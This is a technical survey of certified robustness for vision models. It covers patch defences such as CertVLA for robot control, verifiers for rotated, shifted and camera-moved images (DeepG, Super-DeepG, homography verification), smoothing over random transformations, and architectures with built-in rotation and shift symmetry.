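On COCO, PatchDEMUX had an average precision of 85.3% on clean pictures, compared with 91.1% without the defence, and its certified lower bound was 44.9%. On VOC, the corresponding figures were 92.6%, 96.1% and 56.0%. These bounds assume that the attacker can do the most damage to every class at once. But a single patch may not be able to attack both the person and the car in a picture from the same position, so a second procedure in PatchDEMUX gets tighter bounds by comparing the positions where each class is vulnerable.

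### Robot actions

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and a written instruction. At each query, the model outputs a short sequence of movements, and the robot carries out the first few before the next query. A patch in the scene can disturb the model's outputs for many queries in a row.

Double masking relies on identical labels, but two masked pictures almost never give exactly the same robot movements. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the movements to be close enough. It computes a distance d between two movement sequences by taking their difference in each coordinate, dividing it by the largest difference the robot's range allows, and averaging the results.

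How much the movements normally change depends on which part of the scene the masks hide. A mask over the gripper probably matters more than one over a wall. Lu and colleagues therefore run the robot without attacks and record, for each pair of masks i and j, how much adding mask j changes the movements predicted under mask i. The 95th percentile of these distances is the pair's normal variation Qᵢⱼ, and the score of a pair at a new query is

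zᵢⱼ = d / Qᵢⱼ

with a tiny constant added to Qᵢⱼ to avoid division by zero.

At each query, CertVLA looks for a first mask whose scores stay at or below a limit for every second mask. It carries out the movements predicted under the first mask that passes and marks the query as certified. If no mask passes, it uses the movements from one of the masks it tried, without a certificate.

Lu and colleagues calibrate τ on whole episodes, an episode being one complete attempt at a task. For each query in a clean episode, they find the smallest limit that would let at least one first mask pass, and the episode's score is the largest of these limits. If one query needs 1.2 and another needs 1.8, the score is 1.8. With n calibration episodes, τ is the k-th smallest score, where

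k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

A new clean episode then passes at every query with probability at least 1 − α, if it is statistically like the calibration episodes. The main experiments use α = 0.5, so with 19 episodes τ would be the tenth smallest score, and calibration guarantees only that a clean episode passes with probability at least one half. A smaller α would raise τ, which would let more episodes pass but also allow larger deviations.

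The covering argument gives a guarantee for a single query. One of the second masks hides the patch, so the movements predicted with that mask in place are the same as without an attack. If the query passes, the movements the robot carries out are within τ·Qᵢⱼ of those predicted movements. This bounds the distance to a prediction made from a clean image with two masks on it, and that prediction may itself be a bad movement.

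If every query in an episode passes, the guarantee covers the whole episode, even if the patch moves between queries. But each comparison is with the prediction for the situation the robot has actually reached, so small permitted deviations can add up and take the robot somewhere it would not have gone without the patch.

Guaranteeing that the robot completes the task requires a further condition, which Lu and colleagues call dual-mask rollout correctness. Under this condition, any episode in which the movements stay this close to some clean two-mask prediction ends in success. For an image classifier, a researcher can verify two-mask correctness by checking 666 masked pictures. No finite set of trials can confirm the condition for a robot, because it covers every path the robot could take within the permitted deviations.

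Lu and colleagues count an episode as certified if the robot completes the task and every query passes while a particular attack is running. The theorems don't guarantee that queries will pass under a different patch. Unlike certified accuracy for classifiers, the rate of certified episodes is therefore not a lower bound on success under every attack.

On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, the average rates under patch attacks were:

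| Control model | Task completed with the defence | Completed and certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked pictures | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| π₀.₅ | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| π₀ | 83.5% | 61.8% |

The table doesn't show how often an episode passed every check and still failed, a rate that would directly test the extra condition. On a real robot arm with π₀.₅, the success rate was 90% without a patch, 40% with one, and 60% with a patch and CertVLA. In 30% of the attempts, the robot's run was both successful and certified. Each rate comes from only ten attempts.

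The guarantee also requires the patch to stay within the assumed size in every camera's view. One of the robot's two cameras is on its wrist, so a sticker near the target may appear too large for the masks to cover as the robot reaches for the object.

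## How is a network verified against rotated, shifted or scaled images?

A rotation changes almost every pixel, but the new image depends on only one number, the angle. A verifier can therefore try to compute bounds that contain every image produced by a range of angles, then prove that the network labels them all correctly. The proof for the network uses the same bounding methods as for noise. The difficulty is in bounding the earlier step, which computes the rotated image.

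### Resampling a rotated picture

Software rotates a picture by working backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it finds the place in the original that the rotation carries there and reads off the brightness at that place. If u measures the distance to the right of the picture's centre and v the distance above it, a rotation by θ gives the pixel at (u, v) the brightness found at

u′ = u·cos θ + v·sin θ

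v′ = v·cos θ − u·sin θ

Other transformations need only a different inverse map. After a shift by (a, b), the pixel at (u, v) takes its value from (u − a, v − b) in the original image. After enlargement by a factor s, it takes its value from (u/s, v/s).

The source point usually falls between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it. In bilinear interpolation, each pixel's weight is (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance). If the source point is 0.3 pixels to the right of one pixel and 0.6 below it, that pixel gets the weight 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the other three get 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18.

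Take a pixel 20 places to the right of the centre, in a picture that is black except for a horizontal white line, one pixel high, just below it. At an angle θ the source point lies 20·sin θ pixels further down. It moves into the white line and out again on the other side:

| Angle | 0° | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 6° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0 |

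The pixel's brightness peaks at 1 near 2.9° and returns to 0 near 5.7°, so someone who tested only 0° and 6° would find the pixel black both times.

The curve has a sharp corner wherever the source point passes from one group of four pixels to the next. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, describe such curves as nonlinear and non-smooth, which makes their exact highest and lowest values hard to compute. The problem is harder for larger images because pixels farther from the centre reach new rows more often, about every 0.6° of rotation at 100 pixels from the centre compared with every 2.9° at 20 pixels.

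### DeepG: a line above and a line below each curve

The simplest enclosure gives each pixel an interval. For rotations between 0° and 6°, the example pixel's interval is [0, 1], which covers every possible brightness. Separate intervals also don't capture that one angle controls all the pixels, so the verifier has to allow for combinations of pixel values that no rotation produces.

DeepG, a verifier that Mislav Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, instead bounds each pixel by two linear functions of the angle:

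A·θ + B ≤ pixel value ≤ A′·θ + B′

Each pixel has its own four constants, but the angle θ is the same for every pixel, so the verifier can track how the pixels change together. DeepG treats the whole transformation as one function of θ. Mohapatra and colleagues instead bound the sine, the cosine and each step of the interpolation separately, which adds some looseness at every step.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, break DeepG's calculation into three steps. For the lower line, they are:

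1. **Fit a line to samples.** DeepG computes the pixel's value at a number of sampled angles and finds the line that stays below all of them with the smallest average gap. This is a linear program, which a general-purpose solver handles one pixel at a time. The line may still cross the curve between samples.
2. **Limit the slope.** DeepG computes a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between curve and line can change with the angle.
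3. **Shift the line.** Within a piece of the range of width w, the gap can't be smaller than its value at the middle of the piece minus L·w/2. DeepG keeps halving the piece with the lowest such limit until the remaining error is small enough, and then lowers the line accordingly.

The example pixel's value changes by at most 0.35 per degree. If the lower line is flat, the gap anywhere in a piece 0.1° wide is at most 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175 smaller than at the piece's middle. So evaluating the gap at a finite number of angles gives a bound that holds at every angle.

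Straight lines bound the curve poorly over the whole range from 0° to 6° because it rises and then falls. The best upper line drops from 1.9 to 0, with an average height of 0.96, only slightly below the interval's constant upper bound of 1. But if the range is split at 3°, two lines can enclose each half of the curve in a band less than 0.1 wide.

All these verifiers therefore split the range. To certify rotations of up to 30° either way, a verifier might check sixty sub-ranges of 1° each. If the checks succeed on all sixty, the network's output is correct at every angle from −30° to 30°. With several parameters, the numbers of sub-ranges multiply, so splitting the angle, scale and shift into 60 parts each would give 216,000 cases.

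### Two lines on each side

Splitting requires a separate run of the network verifier for every sub-range. Batten and colleagues tried to avoid this by tightening the bounds over the full range. They use two lines above the curve and two below it, and the pixel's value must lie below both upper lines and above both lower lines.

For the example pixel, one upper line follows the rising side of the curve and the other follows the falling side. The two lines meet above the peak, and the bounds enclose half as much area as the interval does. To choose where to divide the range, the method finds the sample farthest from the single-line bound. It then fits each line to the samples in its own part, while requiring the line to be a valid bound at every sample, and shifts the result using a Lipschitz limit, as DeepG does.

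Batten and colleagues say that bounding a pixel-value curve with two lines works best when the curve has one sharp corner. For rotation, the advantage over a single line increased with the angle up to about 15°. For scaling, it was largest at about 1.25 times magnification and then shrank, because the curves had more corners than two lines can follow.

One comparison tested single and double lines on 50 handwritten digits, using the same verifier and no splitting. For a small convolutional network, double lines raised the certified share from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10°, and from 0% to 32% for small shifts. For a two-layer network and a 5° rotation, the share rose only from 26% to 28%. That network could resist only small changes, over which the pixel curves are almost straight, so a second line adds little.

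Batten and colleagues acknowledge that most of their improvement over DeepG came from a more exact verifier rather than from the double lines. With rotations of up to 2° and shears of up to 2% on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 54.2%, the new verifier with single lines 65.0%, and the new verifier with double lines 66.0%.

### Super-DeepG

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA released Super-DeepG in April 2026. It instead keeps DeepG's single lines but computes them quickly enough to use many sub-ranges.

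Super-DeepG replaces the solver in the first step with a formula. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move up and reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG therefore tries every sample as the touching point. The line must not rise above any other sample, so the samples to the left of the touching point set a minimum slope and those to the right set a maximum. The average gap changes in proportion to the slope, so the best slope is one of these two limits. A graphics card can do this for all pixels at once, and ten samples turned out to be enough.

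In the third step, Super-DeepG cuts the range into N equal pieces straight away instead of halving one piece at a time. To keep the error from this step below ε, it needs

N ≥ L·(width of the range)/(2ε)

On handwritten digits, with a 1° range, about 250 pieces kept the error to 0.001 of the brightness scale.

The following results are for rotations within ±30° on the first 100 digits of the MNIST test set, of which the network classifies 98 correctly without rotation:

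| Method | Sub-range | Certified | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.4 |
| Batten and colleagues | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.1 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.4 |

With the same sub-ranges, double lines certify more digits than single lines. Splitting the range more finely helps more, and with 1° sub-ranges Super-DeepG certifies every digit the network classifies correctly.

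Of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network classifies 74 correctly, and DeepG and Super-DeepG each certified 65 of those for rotations within ±10°. DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.6, or 1.9 with only ten samples.

The speed-up of several hundred times is partly due to hardware. DeepG can't use a GPU, so Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ran it on a CPU, and they note that it was slower than in its original paper. In an earlier test on a different machine, DeepG reached the same 65% in 78 seconds per image, which would make Super-DeepG 10 to 40 times faster.

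### Training on the bounds

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), who wanted to train networks with geometric bounds, introduced that earlier test in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. Training needs new bounds for every batch of images, but DeepG takes seconds or minutes per image.

Yang and colleagues went back to intervals because they are quick to compute. The source points and interpolation weights depend only on the range of angles and the size of the image, not on its content, so their program, the Fast Geometric Verifier, computes them once and reuses them for every image in the batch. More than 99% of the weights are usually zero, because a source point has only a few neighbours, so the program stores and multiplies only the nonzero ones.

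In one example, a 3 × 3 picture is scaled by up to 2% either way. The top-left pixel has a brightness of 0.55, and its neighbours have 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. The pixel's own weight lies between 0.96 and 1, the two adjacent pixels each get between 0 and 0.02, and the diagonal one gets at most 0.0004. Multiplying each brightness by its lowest and highest weights and adding up the products gives a new brightness between 0.53 and 0.57. The upper limit is too high, since an average of pixels no brighter than 0.55 can't be 0.57. This happens because each weight has its own interval, so the calculation allows all the weights to reach their maximum at the same time.

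The error shrinks with the range, so Yang and colleagues use very small sub-ranges. Training on all of them would take too long. For each batch, they instead draw a random angle θ and bound only the pictures between θ − ν and θ + ν, where ν is a small fixed amount. The training loss is

κ · (loss on the picture rotated by θ) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss over the small range)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, so the network first learns the ordinary task. Over many batches, the random ranges cover all the angles.

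The table compares the resulting networks with networks trained on adversarial examples and certified by DeepG. Yang and colleagues certified 10,000 pictures, while the DeepG results cover only 100 because DeepG is much slower.

| Allowed changes | DeepG: clean | DeepG: certified | DeepG: seconds | Yang: clean | Yang: certified | Yang: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 86% | 19 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.0005 |
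| MNIST, shifts of ±2 pixels | 99.1% | 77% | 368 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 0.009 |
| MNIST, rotation ±5° with scaling, contrast and brightness | 99.3% | 34% | 155 | 99.1% | 92.6% | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2% | 65% | 78 | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° with shear | 68.5% | 39% | 19 | 70.1% | 51.0% | 0.3 |

The difference in the first row overstates the benefit of training because DeepG's 86% comes from using 6° sub-ranges. In Super-DeepG's tests, 1° sub-ranges raise it to 98%. The third row is more convincing because combined changes need too many sub-ranges for a slow verifier, while the Fast Geometric Verifier handles them in milliseconds.

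The fast verifier needs a network trained for it. When Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-10 network that Super-DeepG had certified at 65%, it certified only 23%. Making the sub-ranges ten times smaller increased the time from 44 to 443 seconds per image without certifying any more. In exact arithmetic, smaller ranges should eventually give tight bounds, so rounding error probably sets the limit.

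Yang and colleagues also trained a network that steers a car from camera images. With ordinary training, the certified range of steering angles under a ±2° rotation averaged 180° wide, which guarantees nothing. With the new training, it averaged 5.4° wide, and the average error on unrotated images fell from 6.1° to 5.4°. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, gave a lower error of 4.9°, but its certified range was 178° wide.

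On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small pictures, a large network trained this way reached 32.2% clean accuracy and 17.4% certified accuracy for rotations within ±5°. Super-DeepG later certified 18 of 100 pictures for the same rotations, using a network with no geometric training. That network classified 59 of the 100 unaltered pictures correctly, so it was much more accurate than the first network at about the same certified accuracy.

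### Smoothing over random transformations

Randomized smoothing doesn't need to bound the network, so it works on full-size ImageNet images. The natural version for rotation would classify the image at many random angles and take a vote. If an attacker's rotation by α followed by the defender's random rotation by β equals a single rotation by α + β, the attacker has only shifted the distribution of random angles. The formula for Gaussian noise on pixels then applies to the angle. With angles that have a standard deviation of 10°, a top label that wins 90% of the votes and a runner-up with 10%, the prediction would stay the same for rotations up to 12.8°.

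Interpolation breaks this argument because the rotations don't add up exactly. A row of five pixels shows why, with a shift in place of a rotation. Start with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0:

- A shift by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.
- A shift by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and another half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25.

Shifting an image by one pixel can give a different result from shifting it by half a pixel twice. If the image is a single pixel of value 1 on a black background, the one-pixel shift moves it intact, but with linear interpolation the two half-pixel shifts blur it into three pixels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The ℓ₂ distance between the results is 0.61. Similarly, an attacker's rotated image has already been interpolated once when the defender's random rotation blurs it again. Rotation also pushes the corners out of the frame, and rotating back can't restore them.

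Marc Fischer, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev addressed this in 2020 by rotating the picture at random and also adding Gaussian noise to its pixels. The pixel noise has to protect the prediction against the interpolation error. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it lets the prediction tolerate an ℓ₂ change of 0.64 when the labels split 90% to 10%, just enough for the row above. The method has three versions, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how each bounds the error. One is heuristic, one holds for typical pictures from a distribution, and one computes a bound for the individual picture.

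TSS, by Li and colleagues, smooths the picture with pixel noise at many sampled angles instead of rotating it at random, so it avoids adding up rotations. The samples may have to be very close together, since the picture at every angle in between must lie within the safe ℓ₂ radius of a sampled one. If every colour value in a 224 × 224 picture changed as fast as the example pixel, at 0.35 per degree, the picture would move an ℓ₂ distance of 0.64 in less than 0.005°. Covering ±30° would then take some 6,000 samples, about 0.01° apart. Real pictures change more slowly because they have large smooth areas.

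GSmooth, which Zhongkai Hao and colleagues proposed in 2022, extends smoothing to changes that have no simple formula, such as defocus blur. It trains a separate network to approximate the transformation and adds the noise inside that network. The guarantee for the real transformation also depends on how well this network approximates it.

Li and colleagues certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations within ±30°, while verifiers that bound every activation have reached only ±5° on Tiny ImageNet. But the two kinds of certificate aren't equivalent. Yang and colleagues object that smoothing may falsely label a vulnerable range as robust, which they consider inadequate for uses such as self-driving cars. The defender can make that probability small by drawing more samples, but not zero. The smoothing guarantee also applies to the vote over many runs of the network, not to a single run,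 so the deployed system may need up to 10,000 runs per image, while a network certified by Super-DeepG needs one.

### When the camera moves

When a camera turns, the near and far parts of a scene shift by different amounts, which none of the formulas above can reproduce. For a flat surface such as a road sign or a runway, though, a formula called a homography describes the change exactly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for these transformations.

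If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ and its focal length is f pixels, a pixel at horizontal distance u from the centre takes its value from the horizontal position

u′ = f·(f·sin ψ + u·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − u·sin ψ)

The denominator accounts for perspective. It can reach zero, where the formula breaks down and has no Lipschitz limit, but in the tests by Durand and colleagues this would happen only at angles above 72°, and the ranges they verify are much smaller. They derive the greatest slope of the formula and then apply the double lines of Batten and colleagues. Durand and colleagues give an example in which one pixel of a stop-sign picture goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns by 10°.

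They also sped up the older method. For ordinary rotations of 5° on CIFAR-10 images, computing the bounds took 99 seconds instead of 910. The gain was much smaller at 20°, where it took 531 seconds instead of 891.

They then tested networks from the verifiers' yearly contest on 100 pictures per dataset, with turns of up to 5° and movements of up to one metre:

| Camera movement | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
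|---|---|---|
| Tilting sideways (roll) | 61% | 69% |
| Turning left or right (yaw) | 25% | 7% |
| Tilting up or down (pitch) | 5% | 10% |
| Moving sideways | 73% | 83% |
| Moving forwards | 50% | 21% |
| Moving vertically | 53% | 24% |

Results are best for roll and sideways movement. Under the paper's assumptions, these are exactly a rotation and a shear of the flat picture, which networks are often trained on. The verifier certified none of the traffic-sign pictures for any movement, though 178 of those tests ran out of time.

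The case closest to actual use is a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. Durand and colleagues trained it on pictures of landing approaches without any robustness objective. They certified 16% of the test pictures for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

These are very small changes. By the paper's formula, raising a level camera by 10 cm at a height of 50 metres moves a pixel 100 rows from the centre by only 0.2 rows. Still, the low rates don't prove that the classifier fails on the other pictures, because the bounds also include pictures the camera can't produce. The rates also depend heavily on the size of the range. On MNIST, the certified share under yaw fell from 76% for a 1° range to 25% for 5° and zero for 10°. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range, which raised Super-DeepG's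 rates considerably. It is therefore unclear how much of the runway result comes from the classifier and how much from the bounds.

The filling at the picture's edge also affects the result. When a camera turns, part of the new view lies outside the old picture, so the software has to fill it in. On CIFAR-10 with yaw of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of pictures with black filling and 42% when they repeated the edge pixels or mirrored the picture. At 5° the rates were 7%, 8% and 9%, respectively. They attribute the difference to the hard borders that black filling creates, which cause a distribution shift, meaning that the pictures differ from those the network was trained on. Mirrored filling did not help the traffic-sign networks, whose certified rate stayed at zero. A real camera would capture more of the scene at the edge, so a certificate covers the pictures that the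 software produces, which differ somewhat from those the camera would take.

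## What does symmetry built into an architecture guarantee?

Some architectures guarantee the same final output for every version of an image under certain rotations and shifts, whatever the network's weights. Verifying these transformations then doesn't require bounding the pixels separately for each image and range of angles. The guarantee is exact, but on pixel images it covers only transformations that move pixel values to new positions without interpolation, such as quarter turns.

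### Groups, orbits and equivariance

A square image still fits its frame after a rotation of 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. These four rotations form a group, which is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in a row. Turning by 270°, for example, undoes a turn of 90°. The rotations between −30° and 30° are not a group, because two turns of 20° add up to 40°.

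The action of a group is the rule for how each of its members changes a picture. Here, a quarter turn only moves pixel values to new positions. T_g x denotes the picture x after the turn g, and the orbit of x is the set of all pictures T_g x. The orbit usually contains four pictures, but it contains only one if x is a plain grey square.

A layer Φ is equivariant if

Φ(T_g x) = T′_g Φ(x)

for every picture x and every g in the group. Turning the picture and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then rearranging its output in a matching way, T′_g. The layer is invariant if T′_g changes nothing, so that Φ(T_g x) = Φ(x).

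An ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts, except near the image border, because it applies the same filter at every position. It isn't equivariant to rotation. A filter that responds to horizontal edges stops responding to them when the image is rotated by 90°.

### Group convolution

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended convolution to quarter turns by applying rotated copies of each filter as well as shifted ones. The first layer computes

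[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) · ψ(g⁻¹y)

where f is the picture, ψ is the filter and y runs over the pixels. Each g combines a shift with one of the four turns, and g⁻¹y is the pixel that g moves to y. If g only shifts, this is ordinary convolution. With the turns included, each filter produces four maps, one for each orientation.

Later layers receive four maps instead of one, so their filters also have four parts, and the sum runs over every combination h of position and orientation:

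[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h) · ψ(g⁻¹h)

The proof that this layer is equivariant takes one line. After a transformation u, the input's value at h is f(u⁻¹h), so the output becomes

Σ_h f(u⁻¹h) · ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σ_h f(h) · ψ(g⁻¹uh) = [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g)

The first step replaces h with uh, which only reorders the terms because h runs over the whole group. The result is the original output, transformed by u. A ReLU acts on each value separately, so it preserves this property. A layer's bias must be the same for all four orientations to preserve it too.

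A 3 × 3 picture shows the effect. The filter covers 2 × 2 pixels and sums the top two. Its rotated copies sum the right, bottom and left pairs. Each copy fits in four positions, so it gives a 2 × 2 map. In the table, a slash marks the end of a row of pixels.

| Filter adds up | Picture: 2 1 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 0 0 | After a 90° clockwise turn: 0 0 2 / 0 1 1 / 0 0 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top two | 3 1 / 1 1 | 0 2 / 1 2 |
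| Right two | 2 0 / 1 0 | 1 3 / 1 1 |
| Bottom two | 1 1 / 0 0 | 1 2 / 0 0 |
| Left two | 2 2 / 0 1 | 0 1 / 0 1 |

Turning the picture rotates each map and moves it one line down the table, with the last map moving to the top. The largest value in the whole column is 3 before and after the turn. A network with only the first filter would get 3 for the original picture and 2 for the turned one, so if it recognised the shape by a value above 2.5, the turn would change its answer.

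### One answer for the whole orbit

Suppose a network F consists of equivariant layers, together called Φ, followed by a pooling step P that takes the maximum or the average over all positions and orientations. Then

F(T_g x) = P(Φ(T_g x)) = P(T′_g Φ(x)) = P(Φ(x)) = F(x)

The second equality is equivariance. The third holds because T′_g only rearranges the values that P pools.

The network therefore labels a picture correctly either in every pose in the orbit or in none of them. When the threat model is the orbit, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy, and certifying a picture takes no computation beyond classifying it once. Super-DeepG needed seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, though it also covers the angles between the poses in the orbit.

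When there are only four poses, running an ordinary classifier on all four and checking the labels can give the same certificate. This becomes impractical for larger groups. For example, quarter turns combined with shifts that wrap around the edges give a 224 × 224 picture 4 × 224 × 224 = 200,704 poses.

The proof would also work if the network pooled over orientations after every layer. But Cohen and Welling point out that this makes features invariant too early, so later layers cannot tell whether the features are in the right arrangement, for example whether a mouth is upright relative to the eyes. It is better to keep the layers equivariant and pool only at the end. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses this design for images of tissue, which have no natural top or bottom. Cohen and Welling's networks reached 2.28% error on randomly rotated handwritten digits,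 the best result at the time.

The task must have the same symmetry as the network. A 6 turned by 180° looks like a 9, so a network invariant to that rotation is guaranteed to give both the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them.

### Averaging and canonical poses

An existing classifier f can also become invariant without any change to its layers. One way is to average its logits over the whole group:

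F(x) = (f(T_1 x) + f(T_2 x) + … + f(T_n x)) / n

where T₁ to T_n are the members of the group. Turning x first only reorders the terms. This works with any architecture, including a vision transformer, but it needs n runs of the classifier.

Another way is to put every picture into a canonical pose before classifying it. For the 3 × 3 example, the rule could be to turn the picture until its brightest corner is at the top left. The original is already in that pose, and the turned version is rotated back to it, so the classifier receives the same input for both and runs only once per picture.

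The rule fails if two corners are equally bright, because it no longer picks a single pose. Frame averaging handles this by averaging the logits over all the tied poses. More generally, it averages over a small set of poses that depends on the picture and turns with it. Canonical poses are still unstable near ties, because a slight change in brightness can make a different corner the brightest and give the classifier a very different input.

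### Strided layers and one-pixel shifts

Many convolutional networks are not invariant to shifts, because they contain strided layers, which save computation by keeping only some values, such as every second one. Convolutional networks were long assumed to be invariant because convolution is equivariant to shifts and many networks end by averaging over all positions. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) cites a finding by Azulay and Weiss that shifting a picture by one pixel can change a network's output with a probability of 30%.

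A row of six pixels illustrates the problem and two ways to fix it. The final averaging step computes the sum in brackets, up to a constant factor.

| Operation | Row: 0 0 3 1 0 0 | Shifted by one: 0 0 0 3 1 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pixels 1, 3 and 5 | 0 3 0 (3) | 0 0 1 (1) |
| Average each pixel with its right neighbour, then keep 1, 3 and 5 | 0 2 0 (2) | 0 1.5 0.5 (2) |
| The same, then subtract 1 and apply ReLU | 0 1 0 (1) | 0 0.5 0 (0.5) |
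| Keep either 1, 3 and 5 or 2, 4 and 6, whichever has the larger norm | 0 3 0 (3) | 0 3 0 (3) |

The usual strided layer always keeps the same positions, so with a stride of two, shifting the input by one pixel brings different values onto them, and shifting it by two realigns them. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern on handwritten digits. Accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size and dipped in between.

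Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also tested shifts of up to 50 pixels on pictures from 160 ImageNet classes. VGG-16, an older network, lost an average of 9 percentage points of accuracy compared with unshifted pictures. It ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every position. When they fed those layers averages over all positions instead, the average loss fell to 5 points and accuracy stayed at about 64%. The network was still not exactly invariant, even though its pooling step would satisfy the proof. As they had expected, none of their changes helped with rotations of up to 20°.

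Blurring before the strided layer, called anti-aliasing, makes the two sums in the second line of the table equal. But the kept values still differ, so their sums differ again after the ReLU. Chaman and Dokmanić show that even an ideal blur can't prevent this. The one exception in their proof is replacing the ReLU with a power such as y², which standard networks don't use. Too much blurring also lowers accuracy.

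The last line of the table shows their fix, adaptive polyphase sampling. A shift moves the pixels from one set of positions to the other, so both versions contain the same two candidates. Choosing the one with the larger norm gives the same values each time, apart from a possible shift, and a later ReLU cannot introduce any other difference. A two-dimensional image has four candidates for a stride of 2, and s² for a stride of s. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks with this layer gave every shifted image the same label as the original, even before training.

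If two candidates had exactly the same norm, the choice between them would be ambiguous. Chaman and Dokmanić regard this as practically impossible for natural images. To certify a particular image, one could rule out a tie by checking the norms while the network runs, because every shifted version of the image has the same norms.

The layer's output does not shift exactly with the input, because the size of its shift depends on which candidate the layer chose. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) describes a matching upsampling layer that corrects this for networks that label every pixel. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) chooses the candidate with a rule learned from data instead of the norm. It points out that a network whose output is always zero is also perfectly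 shift-invariant, so the choice of candidate should also take accuracy into account.

Strides can also break rotation symmetry. *Sample Efficient Semantic Segmentation using Rotation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2018) notes that the choice of stride affects the equivariance of group convolution. On a map six pixels wide, a layer with stride 2 keeps columns 1, 3 and 5, but after a half turn those positions hold the original columns 6, 4 and 2. On a map seven pixels wide, the layer keeps columns 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a half turn only reorders them. A network built from group convolutions can therefore lose its guarantee at some input sizes.

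### What happens at the border

The 100% consistency of adaptive polyphase sampling holds for circular shifts, where pixels that leave one side return on the other, and for convolutions that wrap around in the same way. It also holds when an object shifts within a plain black frame. It does not hold for shifted crops of a photograph, because a moving camera loses one strip of the scene and gains another. Chaman and Dokmanić note that these small differences at the border grow from layer to layer and spread across the whole picture, so invariance is lost even without strides. Surrounding the picture with enough zeros avoids this but takes more memory and time.

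Ordinary shifts are not a group action on a picture with edges. Shifting a three-pixel row one place to the right moves the first two pixels onto the last two, but moves the third out of the picture. Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo (2026), in *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks*, replace the group with a groupoid, which allows transformations that are defined on only part of the picture. Two such transformations can be composed only where the result of the first lies in the region on which the second is defined.

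Their construction also distinguishes interior, edge and corner points, and a motion may only take a point to another of the same kind. The network has separate filters for passing information within and between these kinds, each with its own symmetry constraint. This replaces padding, which Ibort and colleagues say a network can use to work out absolute positions.

Symmetries of the whole rectangle, such as a half turn, stay exact however many layers the network has. A partial symmetry holds on a region that shrinks with depth, because information from outside the region spreads into it. If each of n layers reaches r pixels further, the region loses a margin of ⌊n/2⌋·r pixels, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For example, 16 layers that each reach one pixel further remove a margin of 8 pixels.

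This gives a precise guarantee about the features deep inside the picture, but not yet about its label, because a classifier that pools over the whole picture also pools the margin, where the features may change. Ibort and colleagues checked the constraints numerically to machine precision and tested the network on artificial targets and on a physics equation with fixed boundary values, but not on image classification.

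### When an error bound becomes a certificate

Rotating an image by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90° requires interpolation, which changes pixel values as well as moving them, so the proof fails. A network whose built-in symmetry covers only quarter turns therefore has no guarantee at 45° or even at 3°.

Newer networks define each filter as a smooth function, which can be rotated by any angle and then read off at the pixel positions. They are exactly equivariant for continuous pictures and approximately so for pixels. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors*, bound the error for a whole network:

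|network(rotated picture) − rotated network(picture)| ≤ C̃·‖w − ŵ‖ + C·h²

Here h is the distance between neighbouring pixels. The network learns a stretched version of rotation, described by the parameters w, because a round cup photographed at an angle has an oval rim. The parameters ŵ describe the version that fits the dataset best. If w and ŵ both describe ordinary rotation, only C·h² remains, so halving h cuts the bound to a quarter.

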